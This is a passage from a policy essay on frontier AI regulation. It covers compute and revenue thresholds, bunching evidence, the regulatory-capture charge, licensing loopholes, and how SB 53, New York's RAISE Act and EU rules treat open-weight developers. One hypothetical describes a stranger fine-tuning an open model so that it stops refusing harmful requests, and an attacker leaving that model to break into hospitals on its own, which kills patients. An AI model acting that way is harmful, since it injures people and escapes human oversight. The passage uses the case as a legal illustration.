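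The British government has begun spending 60 million pounds on the first phase of a national "Cyber Shield" and 70 million on a centre that will look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy. Haigh advises organisations to disconnect services that do not need the internet and to fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days. The Firefox result shows why days may be too long. But the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, complains that organisations have got away with "doing tech on the cheap" for decades, and a hospital with old computers cannot replace them in the few months before open models catch up.

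## Startups, growth and the protection of incumbents

Extending frontier rules to more developers would catch more of the dangerous models, but it would also create more work for young companies. Even a rule written for large developers can affect small ones. As computing gets cheaper, more companies cross a fixed compute threshold every year. A growing company takes on many duties at once when it starts to count as large. Large companies may also use contracts to pass some of their duties on to smaller customers and suppliers. Critics such as Sacks suspect that the leading developers support regulation because it will hold back their rivals.

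### More models above a fixed line

No model on the market had used 10^26 operations when the Biden administration chose that figure in 2023, according to Maldonado. xAI's Grok-3 was the first to do so, in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above that threshold by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

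Epoch AI estimates the compute used in the largest training run of each future year from how much the developer will spend on hardware, how much computing each dollar will buy and how long the run will last. In the median scenario, this compute grows 4.6-fold a year. Epoch AI then assumes that other models' compute will be distributed below the largest model's roughly as it has been since 2010, with an adjustment for how many stay close to the leader. Finally, it projects the total number of notable models, draws that many at random from this distribution and counts those above the threshold.

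The answer depends heavily on how much companies invest and how many of them compete near the top.

| Scenario | Cost of the largest computing cluster in 2030 | Models above 10^26 by 2027 | Models above 10^26 by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 80 | 528 |

Epoch AI based these scenarios partly on forecasts from 13 of its own staff. It lowered the investment figures in the two highest scenarios after finding that its first versions needed an unreasonable amount of electricity. The projection dates from May 2025, so it does not include the spending boom of 2026.

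The count includes only models that are publicly known and notable, for example because many people use or cite them. It treats a model and its later refinements as one, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 count once. A law that counted every release separately would cover more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* estimates that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the lower European threshold of 10^25 by the end of 2028. That forecast also relies mainly on Epoch AI's data, so it is not an independent check.

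Maldonado objects that a threshold set to cover a handful of systems will soon cover a couple of hundred. She calls over-inclusion a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose risks far from catastrophic, and adds that it blurs the difference between frontier models and the many other capable models.

The models near the line will certainly stop being frontier models in the ordinary sense. If the largest training run used about 10^26 operations at the start of 2025 and grew 4.6-fold a year, it would use about 2 × 10^29 at the start of 2030, roughly two thousand times as much as a model just above the line. That smaller model might still be dangerous, because better algorithms will let a developer achieve more with 10^26 operations in 2030 than xAI could in 2025. The objection is more convincing as a warning about regulators' time, since officials who must read reports on 200 models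 will read each report less carefully.

The projection also counts models, but the laws mostly regulate developers. If each developer trained ten of the 235 models, there would be about two dozen developers. The smaller ones would have only the basic duties in the three states.

Even so, more small companies will probably have these basic duties over time. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the computing for 10^26 operations cost 70 million dollars. If the price halved every two years, it would be under 9 million dollars by 2030, an amount many start-ups could raise.

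Penalties could matter more to small developers than the duties themselves. The FRONTIER Act would allow fines of up to $1 million per violation per day for breaches of its reporting rules, which include small developers' basic duties, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office. A start-up with $20 million in annual revenue that failed to publish a report could in principle owe that entire amount after 20 days. A court might impose far less, but Anthropic's proposal to tie penalties to a company's global revenue would address the problem directly.

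### Would Anthropic's draft bill cover start-ups?

In October 2026, Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, made the best-known complaint that frontier rules would cover too many companies. Anthropic had shared its draft federal bill, the AEGIS Act, with a few congressional offices. According to 24/7 Wall St., the draft treats models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models. Sacks asked whether that threshold still marked the frontier and warned that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". But he said some of its ideas could be reasonable if Congress limited them to true frontier companies.

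Sacks is right about the compute threshold. The original GPT-4, released in March 2023, is among the models known to exceed it. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a training run at the threshold costs about 7 million dollars.

He is probably wrong about start-ups, because the rules need not depend on compute alone. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which summarises the framework behind the bill, limits the rules to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations and that either earn more than 500 million dollars in AI-related revenue or spend more than 1 billion on AI research and development. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, says the draft translates that framework into legislative language, in a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. If the draft keeps the framework's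 revenue and spending thresholds, a start-up with 20 million dollars in revenue could train such a model without being covered. The rules would apply only to the best-funded start-ups, those that spend more than 1 billion dollars on AI research and development.

In the statement, Cimino answered complaints about state laws, the power to block models, the definition of a catastrophe and the lessons of the summer's incidents, but did not discuss which companies the bill would cover.

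A narrower version of Sacks's charge is harder to dismiss. The framework could bind many companies that are not start-ups but are far behind the frontier. A software company with 600 million dollars in AI revenue could train a modest model for about 1 per cent of that revenue. It would then have to meet the same kinds of testing, outside evaluation and security requirements as Anthropic. More companies will reach this position as ordinary software firms add AI to their products. Inflation would also bring more companies over the threshold. At 3 per cent a year, a threshold of 500 million dollars would be worth about 372 million in today's money after ten years.

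Sacks had made the point more precisely a month earlier, in a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of wanting evaluators "to police competitors who aren’t even at the frontier". Raising the compute threshold would address much of this complaint. Letting a regulator adjust it would do the same, but Bullock found rulemaking "almost nonexistent" in the draft, according to thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Congress might therefore have to correct an outdated threshold itself.

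### The jump in duties

A company that grows past a revenue threshold may lose money on its next few sales. Suppose that a large developer's duties cost 5 million dollars a year, as assumed earlier, and that a company keeps 20 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit before paying for them.

| Annual revenue | Profit before the duties | Profit after the duties |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million (still exempt) | $100 million | $100 million |
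| $510 million | $102 million | $97 million |
| $525 million | $105 million | $100 million |
| $600 million | $120 million | $115 million |

A company that could bring in between 500 and 525 million dollars in revenue makes more profit by stopping at 500. Economists call a jump in costs at a threshold a notch. If many companies respond to it, they cluster just below the threshold, which is known as bunching.

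The notch in this example is too small to matter to a fast-growing challenger. A company that doubles its revenue every year would grow from 500 to 525 million in about 26 days. One that grows by 3 per cent a year would take about 20 months, and might well decide to wait. If the duties cost 50 million dollars, perhaps because they also delayed releases, the unprofitable range would extend to 750 million. The fast-growing company would then need seven months to cross it. Its managers might notice that, but they would be unlikely to turn down business because of it. Many AI companies also run at a loss to gain customers, and their investors would be alarmed if they turned customers away to avoid an audit.

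### Bunching in France and on American stock markets

Evidence from other fields shows that some companies do limit their growth to stay below a regulatory threshold. French employment law adds many duties when a firm has 50 workers, including creating a works council and a health and safety committee, and reporting detailed information on its employees to the government. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied data on French firms from 1995 to 2007. Among manufacturers in 2000, far fewer firms had exactly 50 workers than had 49. The United States had no similar cluster of firms just below 50 workers.

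To estimate the cost of the rules, they used a model in which a manager of ability *α* with *n* workers produces *αf(n)* and pays each worker a wage *w*. Profit depends on whether the firm has passed the threshold:

- with up to 49 workers, profit is *αf(n)* − *wn*;
- with 50 or more, it is *αf(n)* − *τwn* − *F*.

Here *τ* raises the cost of every worker and *F* is a fixed cost. Some managers who could profitably run a firm of, say, 55 workers without the rules make more profit by staying at 49 under them. The most able managers pay the extra costs and expand anyway. From the missing firms above the threshold and the smaller number of large firms, Garicano and colleagues calculated that the rules cost as much as a 2.3 per cent tax on labour. They estimated that the economy loses 3.4 per cent of GDP, mainly because French wages do not fall easily and unemployment rises instead. With fully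 flexible wages, the loss would be 1.3 per cent.

The French result applies only partly to AI. The French burden grows with every worker, while much of the cost of evaluating an AI model is fixed. In the economic model behind the French result, a fixed cost still makes some firms stop growing at the threshold, but it does not shrink firms well above it. An AI audit should therefore distort the decisions of companies near the threshold and have little effect on the largest. Companies can also hold their headcount at 49 more easily than they can hold their revenue at 499 million dollars.

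American securities law offers a closer comparison, because its threshold determines which companies need an extra audit. Section 404(b) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, requires an outside auditor to vouch for a company's internal financial controls. In practice, this applies only to companies with a public float (the market value of the shares that outsiders own) of at least 75 million dollars.

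Dharmapala (2023), in *Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach*, collected public floats from companies' annual filings for 1993 to 2015. He grouped them into intervals of one million dollars, fitted a smooth curve to the groups away from the threshold, and used it to predict how many filings should lie close to the threshold. He found no detectable bunching before the act. From 2003, there were 151 more filings just below the threshold than the 1,121 the curve predicted, an excess of about 13 per cent. Bunching virtually disappeared from 2010 to 2015, even though Congress had by then made the exemption permanent.

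Dharmapala concludes that widespread claims of a heavy burden are doubtful, at least for the later years. He also cautions that bunching alone cannot show whether a company stays above a threshold because complying is cheap or because getting below it is expensive. This caution applies equally to AI.

Some of the methods companies used were harmful in themselves. Dharmapala describes earlier research in which companies near the threshold cut investment, paid out more cash and released bad news in the quarter when the law measured their float. Others classified more of their shareholders as insiders, which lowered their reported float without changing the business. An AI developer close to a threshold might postpone a useful project or reclassify its research spending.

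Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, estimate a higher burden by combining bunching at thresholds of 25, 75 and 700 million dollars with a model of what it costs a company to change its float. They estimate that disclosure and governance rules cost the median American public company 4.1 per cent of its market value in total. Near particular thresholds, the cost is between 1.2 and 1.8 per cent, according to Columbia Business School.

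Ewens and colleagues also found that these costs influence private companies' decisions to go public more than public companies' decisions to stop being public. This somewhat supports the fear that rules discourage newcomers more than they trouble established companies. But the costs explain only a small part of the fall in the number of American public companies, from more than 8,000 in the 1990s to around 4,000.

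Researchers can't repeat these studies in AI because there are too few frontier developers. If three companies report 490 million dollars in revenue, that may be bunching or chance. A regulator would learn more by checking whether a company near the threshold had delayed contracts or moved revenue elsewhere.

### Duties that arrive by contract

An exempt company may still have to meet some of the rules because its business partners insist on it. Under the Illinois act, for instance, a large developer must report a serious incident within 72 hours, so it may require a start-up that runs its model to report problems within 24 hours, to leave time to investigate. The developer may also ask a small data supplier to match its security standards, since a thief could enter through either company.

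Customers can have the same effect. Baker Botts advises companies that buy or depend on advanced AI to discuss testing, incident reporting and security with their suppliers, and expects these subjects to shape future contracts. A hospital choosing between two models may prefer the one whose developer has an audit report. An exempt start-up without a report would then have to buy an audit or risk losing the sale.

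The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018, gives an idea of how strong this pressure can be. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked more than 27,000 websites and the outside firms that provided their advertising, analytics and other services. Within a week of the regulation taking effect, the sites had cut their use of these suppliers by 15 per cent for visitors in the EU. They were more likely to keep the largest suppliers, so the market became 17 per cent more concentrated, with Google and Facebook among the main gainers. Most of the change had faded by the end of the year, though it lasted in advertising.

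The privacy law covers companies of almost every size, so this is evidence about a uniform rule rather than a threshold. It supports giving small developers lighter duties, but it also suggests that exemptions have limits, because the websites chose which suppliers to drop. If customers think a large developer is legally safer, a small one may lose business even when the law imposes no duties on it. Standard contract terms and an inexpensive, recognised form of basic assurance would help small developers more with this problem than a higher revenue threshold.

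### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry, or part of it, bends regulation to its own advantage. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that in October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he said were damaging start-ups. As Fortune (2026) reports the accusation, Anthropic uses fear to win strict rules that only it can easily follow, and so eliminates its competitors. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner says Anthropic is pulling up the ladder behind it.

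The economic reasoning behind the charge is sound. Anthropic has 68 billion dollars in yearly revenue, so a rule that cost it 5 million dollars would be a trivial expense. If the rule prevented rivals from taking even 0.1 per cent of that revenue, it would protect 68 million dollars of sales. A company could therefore support a costly rule purely out of self-interest. Newcomer describes the feared result as a market in which the government has in effect chosen today's leaders as winners.

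Anthropic replies that the laws it supports leave small companies alone. Jack Clark, one of its founders, called Sacks's attack "perplexing". When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it praised the bill for exempting start-ups and smaller companies that were less likely to build powerful models. California's legislators added the revenue test to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups, and later raised the threshold in response to opposition.

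This reply defeats the simplest form of the charge, because incumbents cannot use compliance costs to drive out rivals that are exempt from them. In the French study, small exempt firms were the main winners. With fully flexible wages, their profits rose by about 7 per cent, while those of large firms fell by more than 1 per cent. But AI start-ups should not expect a similar gain. The French firms benefited because regulation reduced demand for workers, which lowered wages. Compulsory evaluation would increase demand for AI specialists, so exempt start-ups might have to pay more for theirs.

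The reply is also incomplete, because the protected start-ups are not the competitors that threaten an incumbent most. A company with 5 million dollars in revenue is unlikely to take many customers from Anthropic next year. One with 600 million might, and it would owe the full duties. At the assumed compliance cost, it would pay about 0.8 per cent of its revenue, more than a hundred times the share Anthropic would pay. That is a disadvantage, but a small one in an industry where leading companies spend billions on chips.

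A company can gain more from rules that require what it already does. Anthropic wrote that SB 53 would formalise practices that it and other frontier developers already followed, such as publishing safety policies and detailed reports on new models. The law therefore added little cost for Anthropic, while a large competitor without such practices would have to create them. This would be capture aimed at other large companies rather than start-ups. But any good safety rule costs careless companies more than careful ones, so the difference in cost does not show why Anthropic supported the law.

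Not all large companies have acted as if the rules protected them. Amazon, Google and Meta belong to CCIA, which opposed the California and New York bills. If disclosure rules effectively kept out newcomers, these companies should have welcomed the bills.

Sacks's description of the market weakens his argument too. In September 2026 he said that Anthropic and OpenAI had a duopoly at the frontier. By then, California's law had been in force for less than nine months, and the heavier duties in Illinois had not begun. Compliance costs can hardly explain a lead that the two companies built through computing power, research and access to capital.

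In the same post, Sacks made a more serious complaint about competition, accusing the two companies of seeking relief from antitrust law so that they could form a cartel. If leading developers agreed to slow down together, they could limit competition directly, whatever the rules on testing cost. A revenue exemption would not prevent such an agreement. Start-ups might even benefit from a pause by the leaders, unless the agreement or a related law also stopped start-ups from catching up.

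Fortune's answer to the critics is that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. That is true, but some of them have few competitors, such as the market for large passenger jets, where two companies make most of the world's supply. High development costs explain much of that, but strict certification also makes entry harder. Current AI laws are much less strict than aircraft certification, since a developer does not need a government licence before releasing a model. If legislators later required one, waiting for approval could hurt a start-up with six months of cash far more than it would hurt Anthropic, and the charge of regulatory capture would deserve more weight.

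### Splitting a company and licensing a model

Companies near a threshold have an incentive to restructure to stay below it. The most obvious way is to split the business so that one subsidiary trains the model and has almost no revenue, while another sells access to it. The affiliate rules in the state laws already prevent this.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act in the U.S. House of Representatives defines two entities as affiliates if, "through an intermediary", one controls the other or the same owner controls both. Read literally, this definition omits a subsidiary that a developer owns directly. American securities rules avoid the gap by covering both direct and indirect control. The bill's drafters presumably meant to do the same, and a few extra words would fix the definition.

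Affiliate rules can also cover companies that lawmakers did not mean to regulate heavily. Suppose a retailer with 50 billion dollars in sales buys a majority of a start-up that has trained one model above 10^26 operations. Under the state laws, the start-up becomes a large developer even if its AI business earns almost nothing. A founder who wants to avoid that may sell only a minority stake or look for a different investor. Anthropic's framework reduces the problem by counting only AI-related revenue, but this leads to arguments about which revenue counts.

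Licensing, a form of the outsourcing that Chilson warned about, is harder to police than splitting because the companies can be truly separate. Suppose a start-up trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and licenses it for $60 million a year to a technology company, which earns $3 billion selling services based on the model. Under the state laws, the start-up has only the basic duties, and the technology company has none because it didn't train a model.

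The FRONTIER Act would give a similar result. The start-up's $180 million over 36 months would meet the revenue test for a large developer, but the company would also need to have spent $1 billion on AI development. The bill covers an entity that "initiated the training" of a frontier model. A regulator might argue that this includes a customer that ordered the run, but the phrase more probably refers to a developer whose training run is still under way.

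Legislators could close this route by counting a customer as a developer when it pays for most of the training or holds exclusive rights to the model. They should leave ordinary licensing alone, because thousands of small businesses would come under the law if every company that bought access to a frontier model took on the developer's duties. The large customer also has reasons to hesitate, since it would depend on a small supplier that it does not control and that a competitor might buy.

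A company can also change the timing of its revenue. The state laws use revenue from the previous calendar year, so a developer at 495 million dollars in December might delay a contract until January. If it keeps growing, this postpones the laws' requirements by a year at most. The FRONTIER Act makes such a delay less useful by adding up revenue and spending over 36 months and checking the total on the first day of every month.

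### Softening the threshold

Grace periods give a growing company time to hire staff and find an auditor. The state laws contain a short one by accident, since a company that passes 500 million dollars in annual revenue in March does not count as large until the following January. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers that already qualify as large when it becomes law would have a year to publish a framework and arrange an audit, but a company that first qualified two years later would have only 90 days.

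The difference in deadlines makes some sense, because later companies could copy published frameworks and would see the threshold coming. But auditors may be scarce, and today's leaders already have safety teams. Giving every new large developer a year for the audit, while keeping the 90-day deadline for the framework, would remove an advantage for incumbents with little loss of safety. Action against an evident danger should not have to wait for either deadline, and the bill's emergency powers already cover developers of every size.

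Graduated duties reduce the jump in obligations at the threshold. A levy is the easiest to graduate. If a developer paid 1 per cent of its revenue above 500 million dollars, it would owe 250,000 dollars at 525 million and 5 million at 1 billion. It would keep most of the profit on each extra sale, so the levy would give it no reason to stop growing. Duties such as audits can't be increased in such small steps, but a legislature can introduce them in stages. A new large developer might publish its framework in the first year, add summaries of its risk assessments in the second and hire an auditor in the third.

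The FRONTIER Act's three tiers make each increase in duties smaller than it would be under a single threshold. However, more tiers give companies more thresholds to avoid and officials more work deciding which ones a company has crossed. Delaying duties until a company grows is also unsuitable if its model is already dangerous. Therefore, only duties that concern a company's general management should phase in with its size, while tests for severe capabilities should depend on the model.

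Thresholds also need regular review, since any fixed number will become wrong. LawAI, the think tank where Bullock works, recommends that a law state its purpose, require periodic reviews and name a body with the information and expertise to update the definitions. It also recommends combining compute thresholds with exemptions, tiers and capability evaluations, and checking how easily companies could get around each part.

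One option is to set the compute threshold at a fraction of the largest current training run. In Epoch AI's median projection, about 11 notable models released in 2030 will use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. A threshold of one tenth would exempt far more small developers than a fixed threshold of 10^26, which more than 200 models will have passed by then. But like Maldonado's moving definition, it would also exempt older models that may still be dangerous. A reviewer could prevent this by raising the threshold only after testing a sample of the models that would become exempt.

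Lobbying can also affect who has the power to change a threshold. An early version of SB 53 let California's attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. Legislators replaced that power with yearly recommendations to the legislature, one of several changes made to meet opponents' concerns. This gave start-ups some protection against an official suddenly lowering the revenue threshold, but it also removed a quick way to raise an outdated compute threshold, which now takes a new act of the legislature each time.

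## Open-source and academic developers

Revenue is a poor guide to how the law should treat developers that give their models away. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter defending open-weight models, lists Google, Amazon and Nvidia as signatories, along with EleutherAI, a small non-profit research group. Exempting every open developer would free some of the world's richest companies from their duties, while treating them all like Google would require volunteers to run a compliance department.

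A developer's size affects whether it can pay for testing, but not how much control it has over a model once the weights are public. Google has no more power than EleutherAI over copies that other people have downloaded.

"Open source" is a stricter term than "open weight". Slater's *Supporting Openness & Safety* (2026) explains that open-source software gives everyone lasting permission to use, study, modify and redistribute it, so the original developer generally cannot take it back. Some companies publish a model's weights but withhold part of that permission, for example by forbidding commercial use.

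### Which duties survive publication

| Duty | What the developer can do once the weights are public | What a hosting platform could do |
|---|---|---|
| Test for dangerous abilities | Keep testing, but no longer withhold the model | Screen the most popular models |
| Monitor use | Watch only its own service | Watch customers, if it runs the model for them |
| Report incidents | Report those it hears about | Report those on its service |
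| Withdraw the model | Stop distributing it, but not recall copies | Delete its own copy and cut off customers |
| Update reports after a modification | Describe its own changes | Ask uploaders to describe theirs |

Developers of open models can run all the same tests before release as developers of closed ones. They also have a reason to run one more, in which they retrain the model as a malicious user might. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss. If a small project can't afford such work, the reason is its size rather than its openness.

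Incident reporting still applies, but in a weaker form. In California and New York, the reporting deadline starts when the developer learns of an incident, so a developer that never learns of one does not break the reporting rule. Both states also accept reports from the public, so a hospital or a cloud company can report incidents the developer cannot see.

The European Commission can order a provider to recall an open-source model from the market, but this would have little effect because the order would not delete the copies on other people's computers.

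### Hosting platforms

Some platforms only distribute model files. The largest, Hugging Face, held more than 1.5 million public models in 2025 and had seven million users, according to The Digital Insider's *Hugging Face calls for open-source focus in the AI Action Plan*. A short screening test for hacking ability would cost about 2,100 dollars per model, by the earlier estimate, so testing them all would cost more than 3 billion dollars. Most of these models are too weak to need testing. A more realistic duty would cover only popular models derived from a frontier model, and would require the platform to act on credible warnings.

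Other companies run open models on their own computers and sell access. They include Amazon, Microsoft and specialists such as Together AI, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. These hosts can see customers' requests and block abusive ones, much as OpenAI can with its closed models. But competition pushes their prices towards the cost of computing, so a host that paid for careful monitoring would lose business to one that did not. A monitoring duty would therefore have to cover all hosts above a certain size. It would still miss anyone with enough hardware to run the model privately.

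The state laws regulate whoever trained a model, so they impose no duties on anyone for hosting it. California's law may contain one exception, which legislators probably did not intend. It requires a frontier developer to publish a report before it deploys "a new frontier model", but does not specify whose model. Read literally, this would cover a frontier developer that offers another company's open model through its cloud service. In the EU, a developer that uploads its model to someone else's repository remains the provider.

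### When a stranger's version causes harm

Suppose a company with annual revenue of $40 billion trains a model using 2 × 10^26 operations and publishes the weights. A stranger uses 10^22 operations to fine-tune it until it stops refusing harmful requests, then uploads the result under a false name. An attacker tells this version to break into a group of hospitals and leaves it to work alone, and twelve patients die. Assume the rules of California, New York and the EU are all in force and apply to the company.

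California's law has no exemption for open weights. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines "deploy" to include making a model available for modification or copying. The company therefore had to publish its framework and a transparency report summarizing its risk assessments by the time it released the weights. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition. It covers models that operate even partly in New York, and a company that publishes weights cannot realistically keep them out of the state.

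Neither state would require the company to report the twelve deaths. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts as a critical safety incident, but twelve deaths are well below the legal threshold of 50. If a thief had stolen the weights, a single resulting injury would have been enough to require a report. But that rule covers *unauthorised* access or modification, and a company that publishes its weights has generally authorised both. So a company may have fewer incidents to report because it released its model openly, which is hard to justify.

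If 60 patients had died and the company's own model had materially contributed, the company would have had to report. Even then, the attack would count only because the model acted without meaningful human oversight, so an attack that caused the same deaths would fall outside the definition if a hacker supervised every step.

| Who | SB 53 | Amended RAISE Act | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company, by the time of release | Publish framework and risk summaries | The same, and file a disclosure statement and pay an assessment | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model and reduce systemic risks |
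| Company, after 12 deaths | No compulsory report | No compulsory report | Report a serious incident without undue delay |
| Company, after 60 deaths | Report within 15 days of discovery | Report within 72 hours of having reason to believe it happened | The same as after 12 deaths |
| Stranger | Probably nothing | Probably nothing | Nothing, because the change was too small |
| Repository | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing under the rules for model providers |

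The EU is stricter about incidents because it can treat one as serious if it leads, even indirectly, to a single death.

None of these rules determines who should compensate the families. New York's act does not give victims a right to sue, leaves other laws unchanged, and lets a large developer argue that someone else was responsible. The company would blame the stranger and the attacker, but the families could answer that anyone who publishes weights should expect strangers to remove the safeguards.

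#### Who reports on the modified version?

SB 53 requires a new transparency report for "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". In *More on SB 53*, Chilson asks whose modifications count. The original developer may not know that a stranger has modified its model, and with open weights the stranger may be anonymous. Chilson thinks the bill appears to hold the original developer responsible anyway, which would expose it to fines for something beyond its control. He proposed a one-sentence exclusion for changes by unaffiliated third parties, but the section on transparency reports became law without one.

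But the wording supports a narrower reading. A frontier developer must publish the report before or while *deploying* the modified version. Here the stranger deployed it, and the company could not have published a report in time on something it had never heard of. The law also requires a large developer's framework to explain how it decides when "its frontier models" have changed enough to need a new report, which suggests changes the developer makes itself. This reading seems better, but Chilson's sentence would have removed the doubt without reducing safety.

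On the narrower reading, nobody has to report on the stranger's version. Chilson believes that people who fine-tune someone else's model have no duties under the bill. A reader challenged this in the comments, citing the ambiguous rule on counting fine-tuning compute. On the more natural reading of that rule, the stranger is not a frontier developer because they used only a ten-thousandth of the threshold. The law firm Kilpatrick was more cautious. Its *From Transparency to Oversight*, written before New York amended its act, advised companies that use frontier models to check whether fine-tuning or distillation could give them a developer's obligations.

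#### The European test for modifiers

The EU's one-third rule, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* restates, gives a clearer answer. Someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. In the hospital case, a third would be about 6.7 × 10^25 operations, roughly 6,700 times what the stranger used, so the stranger did not become a provider.

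If a modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the Commission sets the threshold for a model with systemic risk at a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. That is a twentieth of the true threshold in this case, so a developer that keeps its training compute secret can subject those who build on its model to a stricter threshold.

A modifier that does pass the test for an ordinary model must document only its own changes and the new training data. If the original model poses systemic risk, the modifier takes on the full systemic-risk duties for its version.

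The Commission explains that an original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. By implication, the provider should foresee smaller modifications and allow for them in its assessment. This division is sensible in the hospital case, where the company would not have to track every stranger's version but would have to ask before release how easily someone could remove the safeguards. The test is less effective against the stranger, since removing safeguards takes very little compute. The Commission also notes in the FAQ that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

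### Universities

New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a consortium that supplies computing to research institutions there. California has no equivalent, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* points out.

If the private university described earlier trained a research model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, California and Illinois would both treat it as a large frontier developer. New York's law would exempt the university if its campus were in New York, but would apply in full if its campus were in California and the model operated in New York. The exemption therefore favours New York's universities rather than research in general. Few universities will train a model this large soon, because the computing would cost 84 million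 dollars at Heim and Koessler's prices.

The EU also has exemptions for models developed for research, according to *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025).

A research exemption makes sense while a model stays in the laboratory, where few people use it and its makers can switch it off. It makes much less sense once the university publishes the weights, because an attacker can use an academic model as easily as a commercial one. The words "to the extent" in New York's exemption might exclude publication, but they might not, since academics normally publish their work. A clearer rule would exempt the experiments but require a test before any public release of a frontier model. Public money could pay for the test.

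### The open-source objections to SB 1047

The best-known dispute about open models and frontier rules was over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. Early versions required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Open-source developers objected that they could not shut down copies on other people's computers, so the requirement would in effect prohibit publishing the weights of a covered model. They also feared being held responsible for harm from versions that other people had altered. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in Fortune that the bill would discourage open development and hurt academic research that relies on it.

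In response, legislators amended the bill to limit the shutdown requirement to models and derivatives the developer controlled. They also made a fine-tuner responsible in its own right if it crossed the bill's separate thresholds for fine-tuning.

These changes removed the impossible duty but did not fully answer the objection. A version that someone else had fine-tuned more cheaply still counted as a derivative of the original model, and the original developer had to take reasonable care that it did not cause catastrophic harm. Critics thought this would make companies afraid to publish weights. Supporters could reply that reasonable care covers what a developer can do before release, such as trying to retrain the model for harmful purposes, and does not require controlling what strangers do with it afterwards. Both sides had a point, since a court would have had to decide how much care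 was reasonable, and a cautious company might have withheld its weights before any court ruled.

Newsom's veto message relied mainly on a different argument, that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them. Bommasani and colleagues record that he then asked Li to help lead the expert group behind the California Report. An early version of SB 53 still would have required large developers to describe their ability to shut down a model, but only to the extent that they controlled it. The enacted law does not list shutdown among the required contents of a framework. SB 53 also replaces SB 1047's duty of care with duties to publish and report, which are much easier for an open developer to perform.

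### What open developers have asked for since

In Europe, open-source organisations mostly asked for rules they could follow. *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (Osborne, 2025), a post for Linux Foundation Europe, welcomed the Act's recognition of open source and its exemptions. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open source, reports in *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules* that the first draft of the code of practice accompanying the Act would have made compliance impossible for open projects. OSI applied to join the drafting and later welcomed the changes, which it said removed a serious barrier.

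By July 2026 the American debate was about whether Washington would restrict open models at all. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* notes that the letter appeared four days after reports of a renewed push to ban Chinese models. The signatories asked the government to avoid premature restrictions and to provide start-ups and researchers with computing, data sets and evaluation tools. They conceded that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse".

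The signatories also want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". This standard is reasonable for risks a developer can correct later, but it is hard to reconcile with their own concession, because by the time someone has demonstrated a catastrophic harm, the weights will be on thousands of computers.

Commercial interests probably influenced who signed the letter. Tom's Hardware reports that none of the first 25 companies sold access to a closed frontier model. Google and OpenAI, which do, added their names later, so the letter was not simply an attack on closed developers. Anthropic is not on the list. Its chief executive has argued that open-weight models are harder to keep safe because their developers cannot revoke access or update the safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Anthropic would also benefit if its customers had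 fewer free alternatives.

Slater offers a more precise principle, that duties should match what a developer knows and controls. His main example is a 2025 California law that requires operating system makers to collect users' ages. This requirement suits Apple, but volunteers maintain many versions of the open-source system Linux, and these versions may have no user accounts. Legislators therefore revised the law to exclude anyone who distributes a system under a licence that lets recipients copy, redistribute and modify it.

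Slater does not conclude that open developers should be exempt from regulation in general. Applied to frontier models, the principle would excuse them from monitoring how strangers use their models. They would still have to test the models, because before release they know and control as much as any closed developer.

### Scrutiny and irreversibility

Open weights reduce the information asymmetry that supporters of frontier rules complain about. Without the company's permission, outside researchers can examine the model's internals, retrain it to bring out hidden abilities and repeat each other's experiments on an identical copy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese open models would be a big problem for research. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* adds that safeguards can stop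 defenders from using closed models to find and fix security flaws.

However, publishing one model's weights doesn't replace the reports that large developers owe on their internal systems.

Opening a model to this scrutiny also makes mistakes permanent. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) acknowledges that users can often remove an open model's safeguards easily, while urging the government to develop safer open models.

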